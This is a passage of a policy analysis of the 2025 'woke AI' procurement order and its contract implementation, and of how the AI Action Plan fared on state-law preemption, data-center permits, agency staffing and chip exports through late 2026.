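The strongest objection is that the government is such a large customer that its terms will affect more than its own contracts. GovExec's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025) reported this worry within days. Trump's remarks at the signing did little to ease it. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), he encouraged "all American companies" to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology".

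Rozenshtein accepted that if the order changed how models spoke to the general public, somebody could make a First Amendment argument based on its effects. He didn't expect that change, mainly for technical reasons. A base model, produced by the first and largest stage of training, learns to predict text from nearly everything on the internet. He thought it very hard to add or remove one ideology from that much data, and understood the research to show that large models were becoming more alike. The system prompt is much easier to change. A company can write one for the government and another for everybody else, or publish the one it already has.

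This reply leaves out fine-tuning, in which developers train a base model further on examples and ratings of good answers. Much of a chatbot's manner and values comes from this stage. DiResta said this was where she had seen the free speech concerns raised. Rozenshtein told her he had that covered, but went on to the law of government speech and never returned to fine-tuning. Keeping two fine-tuned models costs far more than keeping two system prompts, so a company that had to retrain a model for the government might well sell the retrained version to everyone. Frazier had just given an example of how hard these traits can be to remove. OpenAI had unintentionally built a model that flattered its users, and had to work hard to get the flattery out.

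### What "neutral" could mean

The order's supporters and critics often have different things in mind when they talk about neutrality. At least three meanings are in play:

- **Broad tolerance.** A model is open-minded and takes a wide range of opinion seriously. Rozenshtein called this a kind of procedural liberalism and thought it a reasonable thing for a democratic government to want. It has commitments of its own, since it isn't neutral about intolerance.
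- **No deliberate slant.** The developer doesn't build in a political preference, whatever the model may have picked up from its data. The order's word "intentionally" points to this meaning.
- **Strict neutrality.** A model has no worldview at all. Rozenshtein said that this does not exist, because models learn from human writing and philosophers have looked for neutral ground for thousands of years without finding it.

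In 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of a non-white George Washington and racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Rozenshtein blamed a clumsy system prompt that told the model always to be diverse, whereas the order blames the model's training. Either way, Google had made a deliberate choice, so Gemini fails the test of deliberate slant even if nobody at Google wanted those pictures. Publishing the instruction might have satisfied the order's rule on hidden judgments, but the pictures would still have been historically false. The principle of broad tolerance has little to do with the Washington picture, which silences nobody, but it does count against another model in the order's preamble, which refused to celebrate the achievements of white people while celebrating those of other races.

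Strict neutrality would not help fix Gemini, because an image generator given no instructions reproduces the mix of people in its training pictures, which is hardly neutral either. Rozenshtein had written about the affair with James Grimmelmann and Blake Reid in *Generative Baseline Hell and the Regulation of Machine-Learning Foundation Models*, which Lawfare lists in its notes to the episode. He said their point was that Gemini was a bad model because it gave users what they plainly didn't want, and that its lack of neutrality was irrelevant.

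Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, went wrong in the other direction a few weeks before the order. Its system prompt told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and it ended up calling itself "MechaHitler". Yet xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, so Grok would have counted as ideologically neutral on Rozenshtein's reading of the disclosure option, which is a good reason to doubt either his reading or the option itself.

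DiResta also described how X users had taken to asking Grok whether posts were true. She thought it did quite a good job, relying on scientific journals and mainstream news. When it confirmed that humans contribute to climate change, some users were furious. Musk said it gave certain sources too much weight and promised to fix it, and by her account its answers on prominent topics then shifted considerably. This is a clear case of deliberate slant. But relying on journals was also a choice, and a model that gave every source equal weight could not check facts. On questions such as whether vaccines cause autism, a model that treats both sides alike violates the truth-seeking principle.

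The Action Plan asks the government to contract only with developers whose systems are "free from top-down ideological bias". On the July panel, Chilson drew attention to "top-down", which describes slant that a developer imposes better than slant that a model absorbs. Developer-imposed slant is the most workable of the three meanings, though an agency would need evidence of what the developer intended, and accidental slant would be allowed.

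### Who decides what is true

Brandt had asked on the same panel who would decide what is true. In procurement, the administration decides, at least at first, and its critics expected it to favor its own side. The Brennan Center's *How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) argues that companies would have to conform to the administration's ideology. In *Trump is targeting 'woke AI.' Here's what that means*, Oremus (2025) reports a similar complaint from Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, that the order rules out left-leaning views but not right-leaning ones.

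The preamble supports them, since every example in it is of left-wing bias. So does the Action Plan's advice on NIST's guide to managing AI risks. R Street's *Trump's woke AI efforts should focus on the real problem* notes that the plan would delete the terms "misinformation", "DEI" and "climate change" from the guide. R Street calls neutrality a worthy goal that doesn't translate into easily enforceable rules.

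City Journal, defending the order, argues that every AI company builds values into its models and that the only question is which ones. This supports the critics, because if a choice of values is unavoidable, a government that selects models for their neutrality is choosing values too. DiResta proposed a more modest remedy, in which developers would reveal their system prompts and researchers would measure how models lean, so that people know what they are using. When Frazier asked which company would gain most from the order, DiResta and Rozenshtein talked about which executives were in Trump's favor, and neither suggested that the most neutral model would win. Rozenshtein added that agencies tend to stay with the cloud provider they already have.

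### From guidance to contracts

OMB issued its guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. Agencies must ask every LLM vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, user guides and a way to report output that violates the principles. Developers commonly produce most of this anyway. An agency that wants more may ask about system prompts, fine-tuning, content filters and tests for bias. Kraus (2025) points out in *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order* that it may also ask about changes made to comply with foreign or state rules. Because agencies don't have to ask about system prompts, companies may never have to show them, though Rozenshtein had expected companies to publish them as a way to satisfy the order.

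Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) describes the guidance as limited because it bans no particular model and mostly asks for information. The guidance is also fairly sensible about context. According to a footnote, truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents.

Individual agencies went further. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) introduced a contract clause under which a model's default answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The clause mostly covers results rather than developers' intentions, which were the order's concern, and it comes close to the strict neutrality that Rozenshtein thought impossible. Taken literally, a model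 would breach it by contradicting people who believe that vaccines cause autism, even though it also requires accuracy.

The clause requires tests for bias, including "prompt pairs", which repeat a question with the political sides swapped. If the department finds systematic bias, the contractor must correct it at its own expense, and the department can withhold payment if the contractor doesn't. The corrections may include "model or configuration adjustments", which gives the worry about spillover some basis, although a contractor could often change the configuration for just one customer. The clause doesn't cover contracts for managing and operating the department's facilities, for which the department promised separate guidance.

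The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, moved the other way after first tightening its terms. A Lawfare article on its early draft, listed in *Latest in Executive Branch*, was titled "Governance by Sledgehammer". That draft required "commercial efforts" to comply with the principles. The June version dropped the qualifier and required contractors to ensure compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the June text.

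The version that took effect on 19 October 2026 is much weaker. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that it dropped the ban on partisan judgments and most mentions of the principles. A contractor must now make "reasonable efforts" to have its model put accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first. This is roughly the truth-seeking principle, and it keeps the word "objectivity". Rozenshtein had thought the principle "pretty good" apart from that word, since philosophers had never managed to define it.

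Tillipman reacted to the changes with "Hallelujah" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). She thought they reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually. But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, didn't know what that phrase meant and feared it could become a pretext for rejecting a company. CDT's Quinn Anex-Ries saw less room for political abuse than in the earlier drafts, though still some.

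The preamble's language survived at the Pentagon. In January the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy that supports the Brennan Center's reading better than any civilian contract term does. In a passage that R Street's *Tech leader* quotes, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that DEI and "social ideology" had no place in the department, and ordered benchmarks that would make a model's "objectivity" a primary criterion for buying it. The department issued contract templates in October. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory but that each part of the department may adapt the wording to its purchases.

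Rozenshtein had predicted one of two outcomes. Companies might show that they could build neutral, truth-seeking models, and the public would ask why only the government got them. Or the rules might prove technically impossible to meet, with agencies citing national security for everything and companies disclosing their system prompts but changing nothing, making the order "largely irrelevant". So far the result is closer to irrelevance. GSA has largely dropped neutrality as a contract duty, and there is little public evidence that any developer has changed a model or lost a contract because of the principles. But he was wrong about how this would happen. The Pentagon, which had the best claim to the national security exception, wrote its own demands for objectivity, and Energy's clause would have real force if an official used it. OMB's guidance expires in December 2027 unless its director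 extends it.

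## State laws, permits, exports and staff: whether the plan could be carried out

The rules on "woke AI" grew weaker as agencies turned them into contract terms, and the rest of the Action Plan also depended on what agencies did with it. Five days after the plan's release, Frazier argued that whether it lasted would depend on which of its 90 recommendations the administration put first, whether agencies had the people and money to act on them, and how the public came to feel about AI.

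He expected construction to move fastest, because the Department of Energy already had infrastructure work under way and Congress likes projects that create jobs. He expected Democratic governors and Republicans who care about states' rights to resist the proposal to withhold federal money from states with burdensome AI laws.

His example on public opinion was nuclear power, which many Americans turned against after the Three Mile Island accident. Dean Ball, the plan's main drafter, had similar fears. He told Frazier and colleagues in an August 2025 interview that a crisis would probably shape how people saw AI, and he called sexualized chatbots that minors can use a "ticking time bomb". He also worried that data centers would raise electricity bills, and he thought that pointing at China would not satisfy voters in the long run. AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaign for the November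 2026 midterms, according to the Lawfare article *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026).

### Staff and budgets

Frazier's main example of an overloaded agency was NIST, which had already lost many staff. The plan calls for it to revise its guide to managing AI risks, evaluate Chinese frontier models and write technical standards for high-security data centers. The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, also had to run export controls and build up its AI diplomacy while the House was proposing to cut its budget by 2.5 percent. That cut was modest and only proposed, so the staff losses matter more, though Frazier gives no figure for them.

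On the July panel with Frazier and colleagues, Fist said that CAISI, NIST's testing office, had about 20 staff, a "shoestring budget" and no statute formally authorizing it. He thought the plan, together with the tasks Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had recently given the office, went far beyond what its budget could cover. The assessments CAISI has completed suggest that a small team can do a good deal of testing, but the plan also gave it other work. Brandt had the same doubt about the State Department, which was supposed to lead much of the plan's diplomacy but, as she understood it, had lost some of its science and technology staff.

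Chilson replied that the plan was much smaller than the Biden AI order, with far fewer directives, so perhaps agencies had "some resources left over". Frazier conceded the point about size. But an agency that has lost its experts may struggle even with a shorter list. The plan also sets so few deadlines that an understaffed agency can put off most of it without missing one.

Ball said the White House had tried to deal with this in advance. He had a first draft by about the start of May 2025 and spent most of the time until July going through each recommendation with the agencies concerned. They made some items more specific, argued over whether to keep others, and changed some because an agency lacked the people or the money. The White House chose measures that agencies could carry out with what they had, and did not ask to move money between budgets. The plan surprised none of the agencies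 it names. Ball said every agency wanted a mention in every bullet point, and he had to settle the turf wars.

This is good evidence that the agencies were consulted. But an agency can want a mention without committing to the work, and Ball himself said there was "totally execution risk". He said this on his last day at the White House, less than three weeks after the plan came out. One reason he gave for leaving was that carrying out the plan was a management job, which he thought he would do to a "B plus" standard.

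Ball also saw the plan's section headings as a national AI strategy, and the recommendations under them as "dials and knobs" the government could turn immediately. He hoped officials would think of others. On this view, an agency could ignore several recommendations and still serve the strategy, which makes the plan easier to defend and harder to test.

### State laws

Congress has passed no general AI law, so the states have done much of the regulating. Fist said that state legislators had introduced around 600 AI bills in 2024 and nearly twice as many by mid-2025. He thought the median bill "likely pretty bad", because a typical state legislator has three or four staff and no way to research what AI will be able to do in two years.

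In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to one, and Frazier and colleagues devoted the first *Scaling Laws* episode to the defeat. Ball had said in December 2024, before he joined the government, that a bare moratorium would fail politically and was also wrong as policy. He said some conservatives welcome the technology, but others distrust the big technology companies because of what they have done to children or the economy, or because they believe these companies worked against Trump in his first term.

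The Action Plan revived the idea in a milder form. It recommends that agencies limit funding for states whose AI rules are so burdensome that the money would be wasted. Chilson noticed that this recommendation borrowed language from the Senate's version of the moratorium. He found it full of "squishiness" and wanted it to be stronger. Ball described it as narrowly aimed at the most heavily regulatory state bills and unrelated to laws on deepfakes, for example.

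Ball distinguished this condition from the federal law preempting the states that Trump asked for in his speech the same day. Ball also wanted a single national answer, but he thought companies would have to accept real rules in return. He called the idea that they could escape state law and liability by publishing some documents about their models "complete insanity".

#### The December 2025 order

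Republicans in Congress tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They did not get a law, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* summarizes its main instructions:

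- The attorney general must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department has 90 days to publish an evaluation that identifies "onerous" state laws and those it should refer to the task force.
- Agencies must consider whether they can make discretionary grants depend on a state having no such law, or on its signing a binding agreement about the laws it has.

None of this cancels a state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law, but Congress, not the president, makes federal statutes. As the legal research group LawAI explains, a president generally can't displace state law with an executive order, and the December order doesn't claim to. The administration therefore has to work indirectly, by asking a judge to find that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing statute, or by attaching conditions to federal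 money if Congress has given it the power to do so.

The largest sum at stake was about $21 billion from BEAD, a program that Congress created in 2021 to bring broadband to places without it. The order makes states with onerous AI laws ineligible for this money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". McGrail (2026) argued in the Lawfare article *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* that federal law doesn't allow this. McGrail works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and previously advised a deputy commerce secretary.

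The BEAD statute divides the money among the states by a formula based on how many places lack a connection. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, approves a state's spending plan if the plan is in the public interest and serves the purposes of the act. The administration apparently reasons that AI increases demand for fast networks, so a state that burdens AI undermines the program. McGrail replied that NTIA's power is to judge how a state would spend the money, and that any money a state fails to use must be reallocated under the same formula. He also found no natural limit to the administration's theory, which would equally let NTIA punish a state for its cryptocurrency rules because those affect internet traffic too.

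McGrail expected the states to win even if a court found the BEAD statute ambiguous. The statute never mentions AI, and the Supreme Court requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political significance. The Court also requires Congress to state conditions on grants to the states unambiguously.

The argument seems right to me as far as the statute goes, but getting it heard may be difficult.

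The statute requires challenges to be filed in one federal court in Washington, which must uphold the agency's decisions unless they involved corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. States would have to persuade judges that this limit doesn't cover a decision the agency had no power to make.

#### Pressure without preemption

Chilson had found the plan's condition too soft, but critics saw the order that followed as a way to bully states. The Center for American Progress predicted it would serve mainly as "threat and intimidation". Coercion has a narrower meaning in constitutional law. In its 2012 ruling on the Affordable Care Act, the Supreme Court struck down a threat to more than 10 percent of a state's budget. McGrail calculated that West Virginia, one of the most exposed states, stood to lose about 2.8 percent of one year's budget, and he thought a coercion claim would probably fail.

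However, a threat can work without being unconstitutional. In another Lawfare article, *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism*, Ko and Stroud (2026) call the administration's approach "managed federalism", in which states keep their formal powers but hesitate to use them. In Utah, a Republican legislator's bill on safety and transparency for AI developers passed its committee unanimously, then failed after federal officials and industry opposed it. In Arizona, a proposal to label misleading AI-generated media lost momentum after the December order.

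The Utah case is the better evidence, because federal officials intervened directly. Ko and Stroud took part in the early discussions in Arizona and say only that the order may partly explain what happened. They accept that states have continued to pass more AI legislation, but argue that the total doesn't show which kinds of bill are failing. They may be right, but many bills fail every year, and two examples aren't enough to show that bills aimed at developers now fail more often.

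The administration also went to court. The Justice Department announced its task force in January 2026, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. The essay questions the order's premise that state AI laws are constitutionally suspect. By May the department had joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law.

#### The March framework and Congress

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for the legislation it wanted. Frazier, Toner and Ball (2026), in *Scaling Laws Rapid Response Pod*, noted the next day that officials wanted Congress to act within the year. The framework left consumer protection, fraud and child safety to the states and dropped the explicit threats to funding. Ko and Stroud thought the change was mostly semantic because the December order remained in force. The framework also left the dispute over training AI on copyrighted works to the courts,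 which made the Action Plan's silence on copyright a deliberate policy.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years. It would also write existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By September there was still no consensus, and Trump remained opposed to regulation, Roll Call reported in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

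Congress had not preempted state AI laws by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, one of them from Trahan, and none would override stronger state laws. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith expect the patchwork of state laws to survive, though they think a federal standard is possible. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that Trump could veto any bill. The bargain Ball proposed, preemption in return for real rules, may be the only kind both sides could accept, but neither has agreed to it.

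### Permits

Data centers need a lot of electricity. Fist cited Anthropic's estimate that it would need five gigawatts by 2028 to train its most advanced models, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Egan added that China had brought 400 gigawatts of new power online in the previous year. American companies had started looking abroad for energy, notably to the United Arab Emirates, and she was wary of moving the most powerful systems to countries with ties to China.

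Fist blamed much of the delay at home on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. The reviews and the lawsuits that follow can delay a project for years. Many of the large projects waiting to connect to the grid are clean energy projects, so he thought environmental groups that sued often worked against their own aims.

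The plan's main remedy is the categorical exclusion, which lets an agency decide that a type of activity doesn't need a full review. Fist said an agency could not exclude an entire nuclear reactor this way, but could exclude many of the smaller steps that add months to the schedule, such as soil sampling, preliminary design work, or installing transformers and switchgear before main construction begins. Once one agency has established an exclusion, others can use it.

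He called each measure modest but expected them to have a moderate effect together. When Egan asked whether executive action could overcome long court battles, especially over transmission lines that cross several jurisdictions, he said he was "not optimistic overall". Only Congress could change the underlying law. But he thought the plan might show Republicans in Congress that the White House considered energy for AI a priority.

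The companion order on permits revoked Biden's order on building data centers on federal land, which Trump had left in place in January. In December 2025 the House passed the SPEED Act, a bill to narrow environmental reviews and give opponents much less time to sue. Fist had wanted the plan to encourage roughly these changes. A year later, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith still listed the computing power available from data centers among the matters the new Congress would help decide.

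Ball said the plan's section on the electric grid was the one part he wished had been more specific, but that the ideas behind it "weren't baked yet".

### Exports

Biden's last major step on chip exports was the diffusion rule of January 2025, which would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration dropped it that May. Chilson called it "kind of an anti-diffusion rule" because it restricted many friendly countries, which then had to "beg for chips". The Action Plan instead proposes selling these countries the full AI stack, from chips to finished applications.

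The companion order, the White House's *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), invites groups of companies to propose export packages. Each must include hardware, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for uses such as health care or farming. The companies must name their target countries and explain who will own and run the data centers. In return they get diplomatic help and priority access to federal loans, guarantees and insurance.

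Kratsios, the OSTP director, said the idea came from watching foreign governments struggle to understand what American companies offer while Chinese companies sell simple turnkey packages. Egan had heard something similar from partner countries, which were more interested in useful health applications than in superhuman AI. She thought the government had good reason to step in because American labs concentrate on the frontier, where the money is.

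Egan still wanted to treat chips differently from the rest, because she considered computing power America's most defensible advantage. China might already be ahead in energy and could catch up in data and talent. She would watch closely who received large quantities of chips while promoting American models and applications as widely as possible. The export program makes this difficult because every package must include hardware. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* offers a partial solution. If American chips abroad run only American models for agreed purposes, the risk of diversion or misuse is much lower.

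Chilson, who liked the program's aim, warned that it left plenty of room for officials to micromanage trade and was "not laissez-faire". IAPS, a think tank on AI policy, asked why companies would join if they could already export without permission. It calculated that the Export-Import Bank could lend about another $100 billion, which would add little to the financing the industry already had. It thought faster export licenses might be the biggest attraction, though these help only with sales that need a license.

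#### From launch to selection

Commerce launched the program in October 2025, on the order's 90-day schedule. By July 2026 it had 78 applications, three times its internal estimate, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). In the same report, officials warned that the Commerce and State departments lacked the staff for their growing commercial diplomacy. Their warning is some of the best support for Frazier's argument about capacity because they had to do the work.

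In November, Commerce chose its first 33 packages. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that the companies get priority in export reviews, the benefit IAPS had expected to matter most. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence".) Commerce met the deadline for starting the program, but sales had hardly begun. According to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026), the department planned to take applications for particular export deals only from 30 November, 16 months after Trump signed the order.

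A large number of applications also doesn't show that the program increases exports. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the program could end up approving deals the industry would pursue anyway. They wanted the government to use it as a tool of foreign policy. Judging it on those terms would require knowing which sales would not have happened without federal help.

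#### Chips for China

Egan had expected strict controls on chips to continue, perhaps in a new version of the diffusion rule, but in December 2025 the administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Frazier and colleagues discussed the decision in the same episode as the order on state AI laws. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chip, but selling it to China went well beyond sharing American technology with allies and is hard to reconcile with Egan's advice to guard computing power above everything else.

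Export policy then tightened. Chinese companies had been using advanced chips without importing them, by renting time in data centers outside China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese lab Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely.

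That estimate supports Egan's view that the United States has most to protect in computing power. It also makes the H200 decision look more damaging, since chips sold to China can replace some of the computing power that Chinese labs can no longer rent abroad. In early December Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defense bill. To enforce the new rule, Commerce also has to find out whom data centers around the world are serving.
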